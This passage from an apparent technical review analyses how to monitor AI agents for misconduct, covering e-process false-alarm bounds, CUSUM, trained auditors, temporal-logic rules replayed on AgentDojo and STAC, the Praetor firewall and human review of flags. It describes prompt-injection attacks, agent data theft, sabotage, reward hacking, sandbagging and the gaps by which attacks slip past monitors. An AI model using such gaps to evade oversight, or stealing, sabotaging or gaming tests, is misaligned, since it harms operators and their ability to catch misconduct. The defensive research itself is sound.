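A monitor that bets the whole dollar from the first action soon has almost nothing left, which is also the problem with Wald's test. It can avoid this by dividing the dollar into 200 equal parts and starting to bet with a different part at each action. The total is still an e-process. A single part must grow 200,000-fold to bring the total to the $1,000 needed for a flag. Two labels in a row multiply a part by about 9,000 and three by about 857,000, so the monitor raises a flag after three. Ville's inequality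 guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%, and the actual rate is 0.02% if errors are independent.

For a session of unknown length, the monitor can give the part that starts at action k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), since these shares add up to 1. Later parts get smaller shares, so at action 200 the monitor needs four labels in a row to raise a flag instead of three.

The same method works for the three-step theft. At each action, the monitor can use the hidden-state model to calculate how probable all the labels so far would be in a session with a theft, and divide that by how probable they would be in a harmless one. If the model is right, this ratio is an e-process, so it reaches 999 in at most about 0.1% of harmless sessions. When 1 in 1,000 sessions contains a theft, a ratio of 999 means a 50% probability of theft, so a monitor that raises a flag at 50% has the same limit on its false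 alarms.

An operator can also use an e-process without a fixed limit. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that one divided by the highest value so far works as a p-value, the chance of seeing evidence this strong in a harmless session. If the highest value is 50, at most 2% of harmless sessions would ever reach it.

The guarantee requires that, at each action, the false-positive rate given everything that came before is no higher than the rate the monitor uses. If the true rate is 0.02, the average multiplier is 1.95, so the expected value of the bets nearly doubles with every action and the guarantee fails. Errors don't have to be independent, but if one mislabelled call makes a second much more likely, the monitor has to use that higher rate for the next action, or the guarantee can fail in the same way. The monitor also has to allow for harmless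 sessions that resemble thefts, such as ones where the agent writes to outside lawyers.

Under similar conditions, CUSUM also has a guarantee. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that it belongs to a class of methods with a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm. With a limit of h, the average is at least eʰ actions, or about 60,000 for h = 11. This bound is well below the million in the table, but it doesn't require errors to be independent. *E-detectors* (2022) extends this approach to observations whose distribution isn't known exactly.

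### Fitting the limit to past runs

In practice nobody knows the exact probability of each score in harmless and harmful sessions. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, estimate the likelihood ratio from past runs and then correct for errors in the estimate. Their system predicts whether an agent will fail at its task, so a false alarm is a flag on a run that would have succeeded. After each action, a "verifier", such as an LLM judge, scores the run so far. The rest of the method has three steps:

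1. On one half of a set of past runs, train a simple statistical model for each step to predict failure from all the scores so far.
2. Convert each prediction into a likelihood ratio by dividing the odds of failure by the overall odds of failure.
3. On the other half, record the highest ratio that each successful run reached, and set the limit so that few successful runs would exceed it.

Using each run's highest ratio accounts for repeated checks, because a run raises a flag if and only if its highest ratio is over the limit. The third step also works for any other score, even one that isn't an e-process.

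A calibrated score alone doesn't control false alarms. In one of Sadhuka and colleagues' examples, 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success, the other 1% have a 50% chance, and the score gives these chances exactly. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance of success would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, far more than 1%, because so many runs have the low score.

One test used questions that require several searches, with Claude Haiku 3.5 as the verifier. The target was at most 40% false alarms.

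| Rule | Successful runs with a flag | Failing runs with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, randomised form of Ville's limit | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, fitted limit | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator (estimated ratio, fitted limit) | 31% | 78% |

The randomised rule comes from *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023). It lowers the limit by a random amount at the end of a run, which catches more failures without weakening the guarantee. The rule slightly missed the target here, probably because the estimated ratios weren't a true e-process. A random limit also seems awkward for a security team, because two identical sessions could get different verdicts.

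On a set of mathematics problems, with a 30% false-alarm target, E-valuator flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Such targets are far too loose for security, and stricter ones need more data. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, E-valuator's third step needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs. A 0.1% rate with 95% confidence requires 2,995 runs. A security monitor would need that many sessions confirmed to be harmless. Sadhuka and colleagues leave unsafe runs to future work.

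*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the likelihood ratio is worth the added complexity. The paper fits a single limit to the verifier's score, much like the third rule in the table. On mathematics problems and harmful conversations, this did about as well as E-valuator and raised alarms earlier, though E-valuator caught more wrong answers on the mathematics problems. The version that applied Ville's limit directly to estimated ratios exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% with one of the two models.

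The two studies got different results for how much the ratio helps, and the quality of the verifier may be one reason. Combining all the scores so far should help more when the verifier is weak. Schirmer and colleagues found that the verifier mattered a great deal. A model trained for one of the conversation datasets detected nearly all harmful outputs, while a general-purpose safety model used on the other detected fewer than 80%. For an operator with few labelled sessions, the single limit is probably the better starting point. It needs only 999 harmless sessions for a 0.1% target if the guarantee holds on average over possible samples, instead of with 95% confidence.

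A more recent method, *Learn then Bet* (2026), learns readable rules for when to intervene and bounds false alarms and misses. All these guarantees assume future sessions resemble the sample. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), an operator who detects a major change in the system may have to suspend the old guarantee and refit the limit.

### Looking for the decisive error

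Another approach is to train a model to decide when to raise the alarm. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the "decisive error" in a failing run, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. After every step, their auditor reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the step and the agent responsible.

One dataset contains 2,272 runs of multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and search tasks. About half are successful runs that passed several checks for hidden errors. Some of the failing runs contain a deliberately inserted error, so its location is known. For the others, GPT-5.4 proposed a decisive step five times, and at least two of three further checks had to confirm the choice.

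They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages. It first learned from pairs of traces that differed by one step, one ending just before the decisive error and the other including it. It then practised naming the exact step, with a higher reward for closer answers. These are the results on 332 test runs:

| Auditor | False alarms on successful runs | Failing runs with the exact step named | Average distance from the right step |
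|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 2.4% | 59.5% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% | 1.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 33.1% | 2.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% | 2.67 |

AgentForesight scored 66.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.6 on the paper's main measure, an F1 score for naming the exact step. This score leaves out alarms on successful runs, where the two models differed most. AgentForesight named the right step in 97 of 163 failing runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 88, which is not a large difference. The general models were not trained on these data and had no fitted limit, so their false alarms mostly show how badly an untuned judge performs when it must give a verdict after every step. The comparison also left out the strongest frontier models.

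AgentForesight also did better than the other models on a separate benchmark, identifying the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. That benchmark contains only failing runs, so it can't confirm the low false-alarm rate. That rate is based on four false alarms in 169 successful runs. In three of the four, an agent made a calculation mistake and then corrected it.

The runs were also short, averaging 11.5 turns. If false alarms occurred at the same rate per turn in a session of 200 actions, about a third of harmless sessions would have one. The approach is also less suited to detecting theft. An agent can steal without making any mistakes in pursuing its goal, so an auditor trained on task failures may miss the theft.

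### The cost of a flag

So far the target for false alarms has been arbitrary, but an operator can derive one from costs. Suppose a review takes $20 of someone's time and stopping a theft saves $10,000. A review is worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 20/10,000, or 0.2%. If 1 in 1,000 sessions involves theft, a likelihood ratio of 2 is enough to justify a review. But at that threshold, Ville's inequality guarantees only that at most half of harmless sessions will raise a flag. With 100,000 sessions a day, that could mean 50,000 reviews a day.

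The number of reviewers therefore probably limits how many flags the monitor can raise. If ten people can each review 20 sessions a day, the monitor can raise 200 flags a day. About 100 sessions a day contain a theft, which leaves roughly 100 flags for false alarms, or 0.1% of harmless sessions.

A flag is worth much more before the e-mail goes out than after. If a review after sending prevents only a tenth of the loss, it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 2%. It makes sense to hold an e-mail on weaker evidence than you would need to investigate one already sent, provided that holding it causes little disruption.

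For a continuing leak, the operator can put a dollar cost on each extra action before the alarm. Suppose 100 sessions a day contain a takeover like the one in the CUSUM example, and each harmful call sends out one batch of records. Raising the limit from 6.86 to 11 reduces false alarms from about 2,000 a day to 20, but about 110 more batches leak each day. The company saves about $39,000 a day on reviews, so the higher limit is better if a leaked batch costs it less than about $350.

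### A second, more expensive check

Checking every action with a strong model is expensive. At the prices Zhang and colleagues report, DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs about $3 per 1,000 checks. Checking 100,000 daily sessions of 200 actions each would cost about $59,000 a day, and more if long sessions make each check longer. Each check also took 26 seconds on average. AgentForesight took about one second per check, but would still need about 240 GPUs running all day for this workload.

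It takes less compute to have a simple monitor read everything and send only the sessions it flags to a stronger one. Schirmer and colleagues suggest escalating in this way to either a better verifier or a person. *SafeDream* starts its second check earlier, when the CUSUM total is close to the limit but still below it. This can catch attacks sooner, whereas a check after the flag can only remove false alarms.

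Suppose the first monitor flags 95% of thefts and 2% of harmless sessions. On a day with 100 thefts in 100,000 sessions, it raises 95 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones, ten times as many as the reviewers can handle. A second check then runs on the flagged sessions. On its own, it would flag 90% of all thefts and 5% of all harmless sessions. If the two checks err independently, both flag 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of harmless sessions. That leaves about 100 false flags, few enough for the reviewers to examine every session that is still flagged.

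If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula for two judges applies. With unequal false-alarm rates p₁ and p₂, the share of harmless sessions that both checks flag is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies the same correlation to their misses.

| Correlation of errors | False flags left | Thefts left | Precision | Thefts found in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 86 | 46% | 86 |
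| 0.1 | 405 | 86 | 18% | 35 |
| 0.3 | 1,014 | 87 | 8% | 16 |

The figures in the last column hold if reviewers choose at random among the remaining flags and always judge correctly. With a correlation of 0.3, the second check removes only half of the false flags instead of 95%, and the reviewers find 16 thefts instead of 86. Ranking the flags by score would help, but only to the extent that the scores still separate thefts from the false flags that both checks accepted. Gao cites earlier work in which monitors ranked agent runs well but didn't give useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

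The operator can find this problem in advance by testing the second check on sessions that the first has wrongly flagged. Testing it on ordinary harmless sessions would give the 5% figure, which doesn't describe how it performs on those wrongly flagged sessions. The second check is more likely to make different errors from the first if it uses different evidence. For the claims agent, it could open the attachment and look for an approval in the company's records, instead of rereading the same log with a larger model.

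## How well do these monitors perform on recorded agent traces?

Most of the examples so far have used assumed error rates, but researchers can measure real ones from recorded agent runs. Kekatos and colleagues replayed three public collections of runs through MonPoly, which checks formulas in metric first-order temporal logic. No agent or LLM ran during the test, so the researchers could apply different rules to the same behaviour.

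The largest collection, AgentDojo, contains simulated office tasks. In some runs, an attacker has planted instructions in an e-mail or other data that the agent reads, and AgentDojo records whether the attack succeeded. The main test used 6,680 attacked runs and 123 harmless ones, all from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, with no defence in place. The attack succeeded in 1,931 runs. The second collection, STAC, has 483 attack chains in which each call looks harmless until the last one completes the damage. The third, R-Judge, has 571 agent records, each labelled safe or unsafe.

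### Five rules and their false alarms

The monitor had five rules, all with the same form as the rule that every external send requires an earlier approval. Each rule flags one type of action if no approval came before it:

- deleting or cancelling something
- turning off a protection
- moving money
- sending, sharing or uploading data
- operating a device or changing a setting

A run counts as flagged if any of the five rules raises a flag.

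| Recorded runs | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| – banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| – Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| – e-mail, calendar and files | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| – travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% | (no harmless runs) |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

For AgentDojo, the middle column covers only attacks that succeeded. In the banking tasks, the monitor flags nearly everything because the attacks try to make the agent send money, which users also ask it to do. In the travel tasks, agents seldom move money or send data, and the monitor misses most attacks and raises few false alarms. R-Judge is hard because most of its unsafe records involve things like bad advice or misinformation. These are harmful because of what the text means, which no rule about types of action can detect.

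The false-alarm rate of 29.3% is based on only 123 harmless runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. A rough check on this rate comes from the 4,749 runs in which the attack failed. The monitor flagged 938 of them, or about 20%, and many of those flags were presumably for the user's ordinary task. The rates also depend on the agent. Across 22 sets of runs from different models, the monitor flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

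A flag from the five rules has a likelihood ratio of 70.1/29.3, or 2.4. If 1 in 1,000 sessions contained an attack and these rates stayed the same, only 0.24% of flags would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules are too imprecise to block actions and better suited to choosing runs for human review. Even using them for review seems optimistic when attacks are rare. At that attack rate, the company with 100,000 sessions and 200 reviews a day would get about 70 correct flags and more than 29,000 false ones.

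The monitoring software did not cause these errors. Four programs flagged the same 347 STAC chains: MonPoly, a formally verified version of MonPoly, the independently written monitor DejaVu, and the researchers' own program. Speed is not an obstacle either, since MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second with no more than 14 MB of memory.

A flag can prevent harm only if it comes before the harmful call or if the monitor checks each call before it runs. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised a flag before the last harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first flag came at that call, and in 29.9% there was no flag. In STAC, where the last call does the damage, a rule raised a flag before the last call in only 11.8% of chains and at the last call in 61.5%.

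The AgentDojo figure may overstate how much warning the monitor gives. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the agent later makes a second payment to an attacker, the monitor flags the first payment and the test counts that flag as an early warning. In banking, where the monitor flags most harmless runs, many of the early warnings could be flags on legitimate payments like this one.

### Approvals and times that the traces lack

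The five rules are supposed to depend on history, because an earlier approval should make a risky action acceptable. But none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user sends one message at the start of each run, then the agent works alone, and none of its 68 tools resembles a request for approval. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, so each rule flags every action of its type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would give the same verdicts.

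In STAC, users send 2.6 messages per run on average, so approvals are possible. Searching the tool names finds an approval in 6 of the 483 chains. Searching the users' messages for language that grants permission finds it in 39 chains, but the permission comes before the harmful step in only 3 of them. It rarely comes first because the agent in these attacks takes the last step without asking the user again.

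Kekatos and colleagues then ran the same search on τ-bench, a collection of 1,980 customer-service runs for an airline and a shop. Its agents must ask the customer to confirm before changing an order or booking. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. Approvals are therefore common in agent traces if the task includes someone who can give them. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't measure how many a monitor would detect. They suggest that the most useful new benchmark would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

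The three attack collections also don't record when calls happened, only their order, so a rule such as "an approval less than 24 hours old" can't be tested on them. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own timed logs instead. On these, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. It also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 artificial traces. The researchers had written those traces for the same rules, so this result shows that the software works as intended but not that the rules would catch real attacks.

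### How labelling errors changed the verdicts

The study contains a natural experiment on wrong labels, because Kekatos and colleagues corrected the keyword classifier's two mistakes one after the other. They first removed the false approvals from Slack tool names, then the false payments from tools that only list past transactions:

| Classifier | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
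|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 31.7% |
| Without the false approvals | 70.2% | 32.5% |
| Also without the false payments | 70.1% | 29.3% |

These changes are what we would expect from each label's position in the formula. Removing the false approvals raised the number of detected attacks by about 165 and exposed one more false alarm among the 123 harmless runs. Removing the false payments eliminated four false alarms and lost almost no detections. In the Slack tasks, where the agents called the two misclassified tools 595 times, removing the false approvals raised the detection rate from 40.3% to 63.9%. A list of misclassified tools would not show that the false approvals reduced detection far more than the false payments did.

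The earlier corrections helped, but the keyword classifier still disagreed with the human labels for some of the 54 hand-checked tools. For example, it recognised only four of the six tools that send data outside and seven of the nine that move money. Replacing its labels with the human ones raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but also raised false alarms from 29.3% to 43.9%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from 2.4 to 1.8.

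More accurate labels thus made the monitor worse at separating attacks from ordinary work. The new labels added actions that the classifier had missed, and without approvals in the trace, the rules flag all of these actions, even those the user wanted. Ignoring every tool with more than one possible type instead gave a ratio of 2.7, because the monitor flagged fewer harmless runs. Improving the action classifier is therefore worthwhile only if the rules can separate harmful actions from legitimate ones of the same type.

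### Rules that check the recipient

AgentDojo's traces contain some of the information needed for that, because many calls include a recipient. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a stricter version of the payment rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. A similar rule for e-mail flags a message only if the address has never appeared in a directory field, such as a list of meeting participants.

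| Rule, applied alone | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% | 1.8 |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.9 |
| Any message or share | 42.5% | 15.2% | 2.8 |
| Message to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% | 3.6 |

The harmless samples here are small, with 25 banking runs and 46 runs for the e-mail rule. Pooling runs from all the models gives stronger evidence. The stricter rules removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs and 37 from 1,376 runs in the office tasks. They couldn't have added any, because each flags a subset of what the original rule flags, but the size of the reduction is still informative.

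The gain is smaller for whole runs. With both stricter rules, false alarms across all AgentDojo tasks fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection stayed at about 70%. Many harmless runs still triggered one of the other rules. In the main test, the four rules that ever raised a flag did so in 4.1%, 6.5%, 10.6% and 13.0% of harmless runs. If these flags were independent, 30.3% of harmless runs would have at least one, close to the measured 29.3%. Each additional rule therefore adds most of its own false alarms to the total, so an operator monitoring for 20 kinds of misconduct needs much more precise rules than one monitoring for a single kind.

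Rules that check where information came from are also only as reliable as the trace itself, and an attacker may be able to influence some of its content.

### A log entry with twelve fields

The twelve-field log entry that Kekatos and colleagues propose would make such rules testable, and useful in practice. For the claims agent, it would allow the following checks:

| Fields | What the monitor could check |
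|---|---|
| timestamp | Whether the approval is recent enough |
| actor, session_id | Which agent made the call, and in which session |
| tool, action | What kind of step it was |
| object, recipient | Whether the file that went out is the one the agent packed, and who received it |
| source, trust_domain | Where the agent got the address, and whether that source is trustworthy |
| approval_id | Which approval, if any, covers this call |
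| state_before, state_after | What the call changed |

Existing benchmarks record the tool and the action, but only sometimes the object and the recipient. The recipient is available in 39% of AgentDojo runs and 58% of STAC chains. None of the benchmarks records timestamps, approval identifiers, session identifiers, trust domains or what changed.

Kekatos and colleagues say the fields are easy to record because the software that runs the agent has all of them when it makes the call. That is probably true of a benchmark, but in a company the approval may be in another system. Kekatos and colleagues also point out that an approval field will stay empty if nobody has a chance to approve anything.

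The fields would remove some of the classifier's work, such as recognising approvals, but no field records whether a file contains restricted data. For the claims agent, the classifier would still have to determine that record 4471 is restricted and that export.zip contains rows from it, and it may be wrong.

### Learning which sequences are normal

A company doesn't have to describe an attack in order to detect it. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, presents Praetor, a firewall that learns what an agent normally does and blocks everything else. It is similar to older security systems that learned the normal sequences of system calls in a Unix program. It works as follows:

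1. The operator collects traces of normal work and verifies that they contain no attacks.
2. Praetor builds an automaton from them. Each state consists of a tool name and the names of up to three tools called just before it, so the same tool in two different contexts has two states. Praetor discards states that are too rare in the traces, with a default minimum of three observations.
3. For each transition, it learns the normal range of the arguments. It widens numerical ranges by 5%. For text, it stores the average meaning of past values, in numerical form, and a maximum distance from that average. Sensitive arguments can have a list of exact permitted values.
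4. While the agent works, Praetor looks up each call before it runs. If the automaton has no such transition, or an argument is outside its range, Praetor blocks the call.

In Dang's example, a customer-service agent reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an e-mail. If a planted instruction makes the agent send an e-mail straight after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the call because that transition never occurred in normal work.

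No judge or trained model classifies the actions, so the labelling errors discussed so far mostly disappear. Errors come instead from differences between the training traces and later work. Each lookup is fast regardless of session length, and the whole check added 2.2 milliseconds per call.

In tests on Agent Security Bench, a public set of attacks on agents, an average of 5.6% of attacks succeeded across five scenarios. In the three scenarios with a fixed workflow, 2.2% succeeded, compared with 12.8% against Aegis, a firewall that inspects each call separately. None of the multi-step attacks succeeded in those three scenarios. In a separate analysis, up to 75% of attacks built from individually valid calls got past Aegis, which supports checking sequences of calls.

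Checking the order of calls provides only part of the protection. Dang inserted 1,000 data-theft sequences into normal traces, and 14 followed a path the automaton allowed. Argument checks stopped all 14, but the sample is so small that as many as 23% of such attacks could get past these checks. When the ranges for text arguments were out of date, 18% of attacks that used synonyms got through. Dang concludes that the final defence is an exact list of permitted values for sensitive arguments.

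The claims agent would depend heavily on such a list. If agents at the insurer often read a record, pack it and send it to the customer's lawyer, the theft follows the same path as normal work, and only the recipient's address differs. Praetor's three-call memory is also too short for the approval rule. An approval 30 calls before the e-mail has no effect on the state, so the automaton can't distinguish an authorised transfer from an unauthorised one.

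On harmless work, Praetor caused 2.0% of tasks to fail. That is much lower than the 29.3% in the AgentDojo replay, but it applies to agents with a narrow job and few tools. An agent with three tools can have at most 120 states, and a modest number of traces will cover the ones that matter. With 20 tools the maximum is about 168,000, and Praetor would block many legitimate sequences because they would appear in the training traces fewer than three times. Dang expects more failed tasks when an agent's work is open-ended, and therefore limits the design to narrow roles.

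Longer sessions would also be interrupted more often. For instance, if the harmless tasks had 10 calls each and wrong blocks were independent, the same error rate per call would interrupt about a third of 200-call sessions.

### When people check the flags

Benchmarks contain a fixed share of attacks, so they can't measure precision in real use. Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published one of the few accounts of people reviewing a monitor's flags on real work. Its detector looks for people who use agents for hacking or other unauthorised activity. It splits long sessions into overlapping pieces, sends suspicious items to a second stage for judgement, and combines the results into one finding per session.

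Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from the company's own data:

| Outcome of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| Needs more context | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or at most 8.0% if every unresolved case were real. Most of the false alarms came from engineers and security staff whose normal work, such as checking permissions or reviewing code for weaknesses, resembles an attack. The detector's confidence didn't help much to separate these false alarms from the real cases. Knowing who had asked for the work and whether they had permission did help, but the AgentDojo traces lack this information.

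Snowflake is describing its own data and its own product, though a precision of 3.4% doesn't make the product look good. It says that the figures don't represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The account doesn't give the total number of sessions, so readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate. The number of misses is also unknown, because the reviewers saw only flagged sessions.

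The strength of the evidence behind a flag is also unknown, because it depends on how common misuse was in Snowflake's sessions. The review implies a likelihood ratio of about 37 if 1 in 1,000 sessions contained misuse, which is far better than the five temporal rules, but only about 3.7 if 1 in 100 did. Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy for faster models when discussing its future plans, but if misuse is rare, a monitor that never raised a flag could be more accurate.

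These calculations assume that the reviewers' decisions are correct, which is doubtful for some kinds of misconduct. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors had 90 minutes to examine a complete trace of a research project and estimate the probability that it contained sabotage. Their median estimate was 54% for sabotaged traces and 40% for harmless ones. At a threshold of 54%, they caught 51% of the sabotaged traces and wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless ones. At a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% of the sabotaged traces but wrongly flagged 73% of the harmless ones.

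A standard measure of such judgements is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 50% by chance. This probability rose from 51% after 30 minutes to 59% after 90, but the uncertainty was large enough that the extra hour may not have helped. If 1% of traces contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of the traces flagged at a 50% threshold would contain it.

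In the previous example of a two-stage monitor with independent errors, reviewers received 86 thefts and about 100 falsely flagged harmless sessions each day, and they always judged correctly. Reviewers as unreliable as these auditors would confirm 44 of the thefts and also 31 of the harmless sessions. This comparison is pessimistic, because a stolen file with a named recipient is probably much easier to verify than subtle sabotage in a research project. But it suggests that a company should measure its reviewers' error rates before it uses their decisions to evaluate a monitor.

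AI auditors seem to do better on reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended task, for example by editing the tests it has to pass. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real cases caught, which would mean a precision of 40%. The auditors caught 71–81% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but all the sandbagging examples were artificial.

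These figures are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than results from a published paper. They also don't establish how good the auditors are. If the 2,000 catches are 98% of all the hacks and 10% of the sessions contained a hack, 3,000 false alarms would mean that the auditors wrongly flagged 16% of harmless sessions. If only 1% of the sessions contained a hack, they would have wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless sessions. The same figures could therefore come from an auditor that is unusable when hacks are rare or from one that is fairly good.

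Reviewing flags also can't reveal harmful actions that never reached the monitor. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, including one that could have left hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards.

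### Errors per action and errors per session

Few studies measure both labelling errors and false alarms on the same sessions, which is necessary to test the calculations of how the first lead to the second. Kekatos and colleagues come closest, because they checked the classifier against human labels and then reran the monitor with different labels. But they measured the classifier's accuracy over 54 tool names rather than over actions, so a mistake about a tool that agents call 500 times counts the same as one about a tool they call once. Their results therefore don't give a hit rate or a false-positive rate per action, and can't be used in the formulas for long sessions.

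Alamdari and colleagues also measured both kinds of error when they tested TRAC, but they used TRAC itself to produce the correct verdicts for comparison. The tests of AgentLTL, ProbGuard and E-valuator don't relate the two kinds of error, since AgentLTL reads exact tool names, ProbGuard takes the current state as known and E-valuator works from a score for the run so far.

LLM judges can provide both measurements in a single answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) numbers every command in a trace and prompts the monitor to list only those that carry out a reward hack, or to return an empty list if the session is legitimate. Each answer therefore classifies every command and also the session, which counts as flagged if the list contains any number. *RH-Detect* (2026) instead prompts for a single probability for the whole transcript, so the answer doesn't show which actions the judge misread.

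The two prompts also define the behaviour differently. *Aligning Autoresearch* restricts it to actions that raise a score by violating the intent of the task. *RH-Detect* includes flattering the evaluator and deliberately performing badly, and asks how likely the user would be to want a flag. The same verdict on a trace could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under the other. Snowflake's reviewers looked instead for unauthorised activity, which depends on facts outside the trace.

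Results that look similar may also have different denominators. In the AgentDojo replay, 577 attacks succeeded without a flag, which is 8.6% of all 6,680 attacked runs. That figure is close to the 5.6% of attacks that succeeded against Praetor, but it is low mostly because of the agent, since only 28.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded even without a monitor. The replay also couldn't stop an attack or show how an agent would respond to a blocked call, and Kekatos and colleagues warn against reading their figure as a success rate under a working defence.

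The false-alarm figures can't be compared directly either. The 29.3% is the share of harmless runs with at least one flag, whereas Praetor's 2.0% is the share of harmless tasks that failed. A blocked agent may find another permitted way to finish its task, so a firewall can interrupt many more tasks than it causes to fail. Snowflake's 561 authorised sessions are counted as a share of flags, not of harmless sessions. Ranking the three systems would require running them all on the same traces with the same definition of a false alarm.
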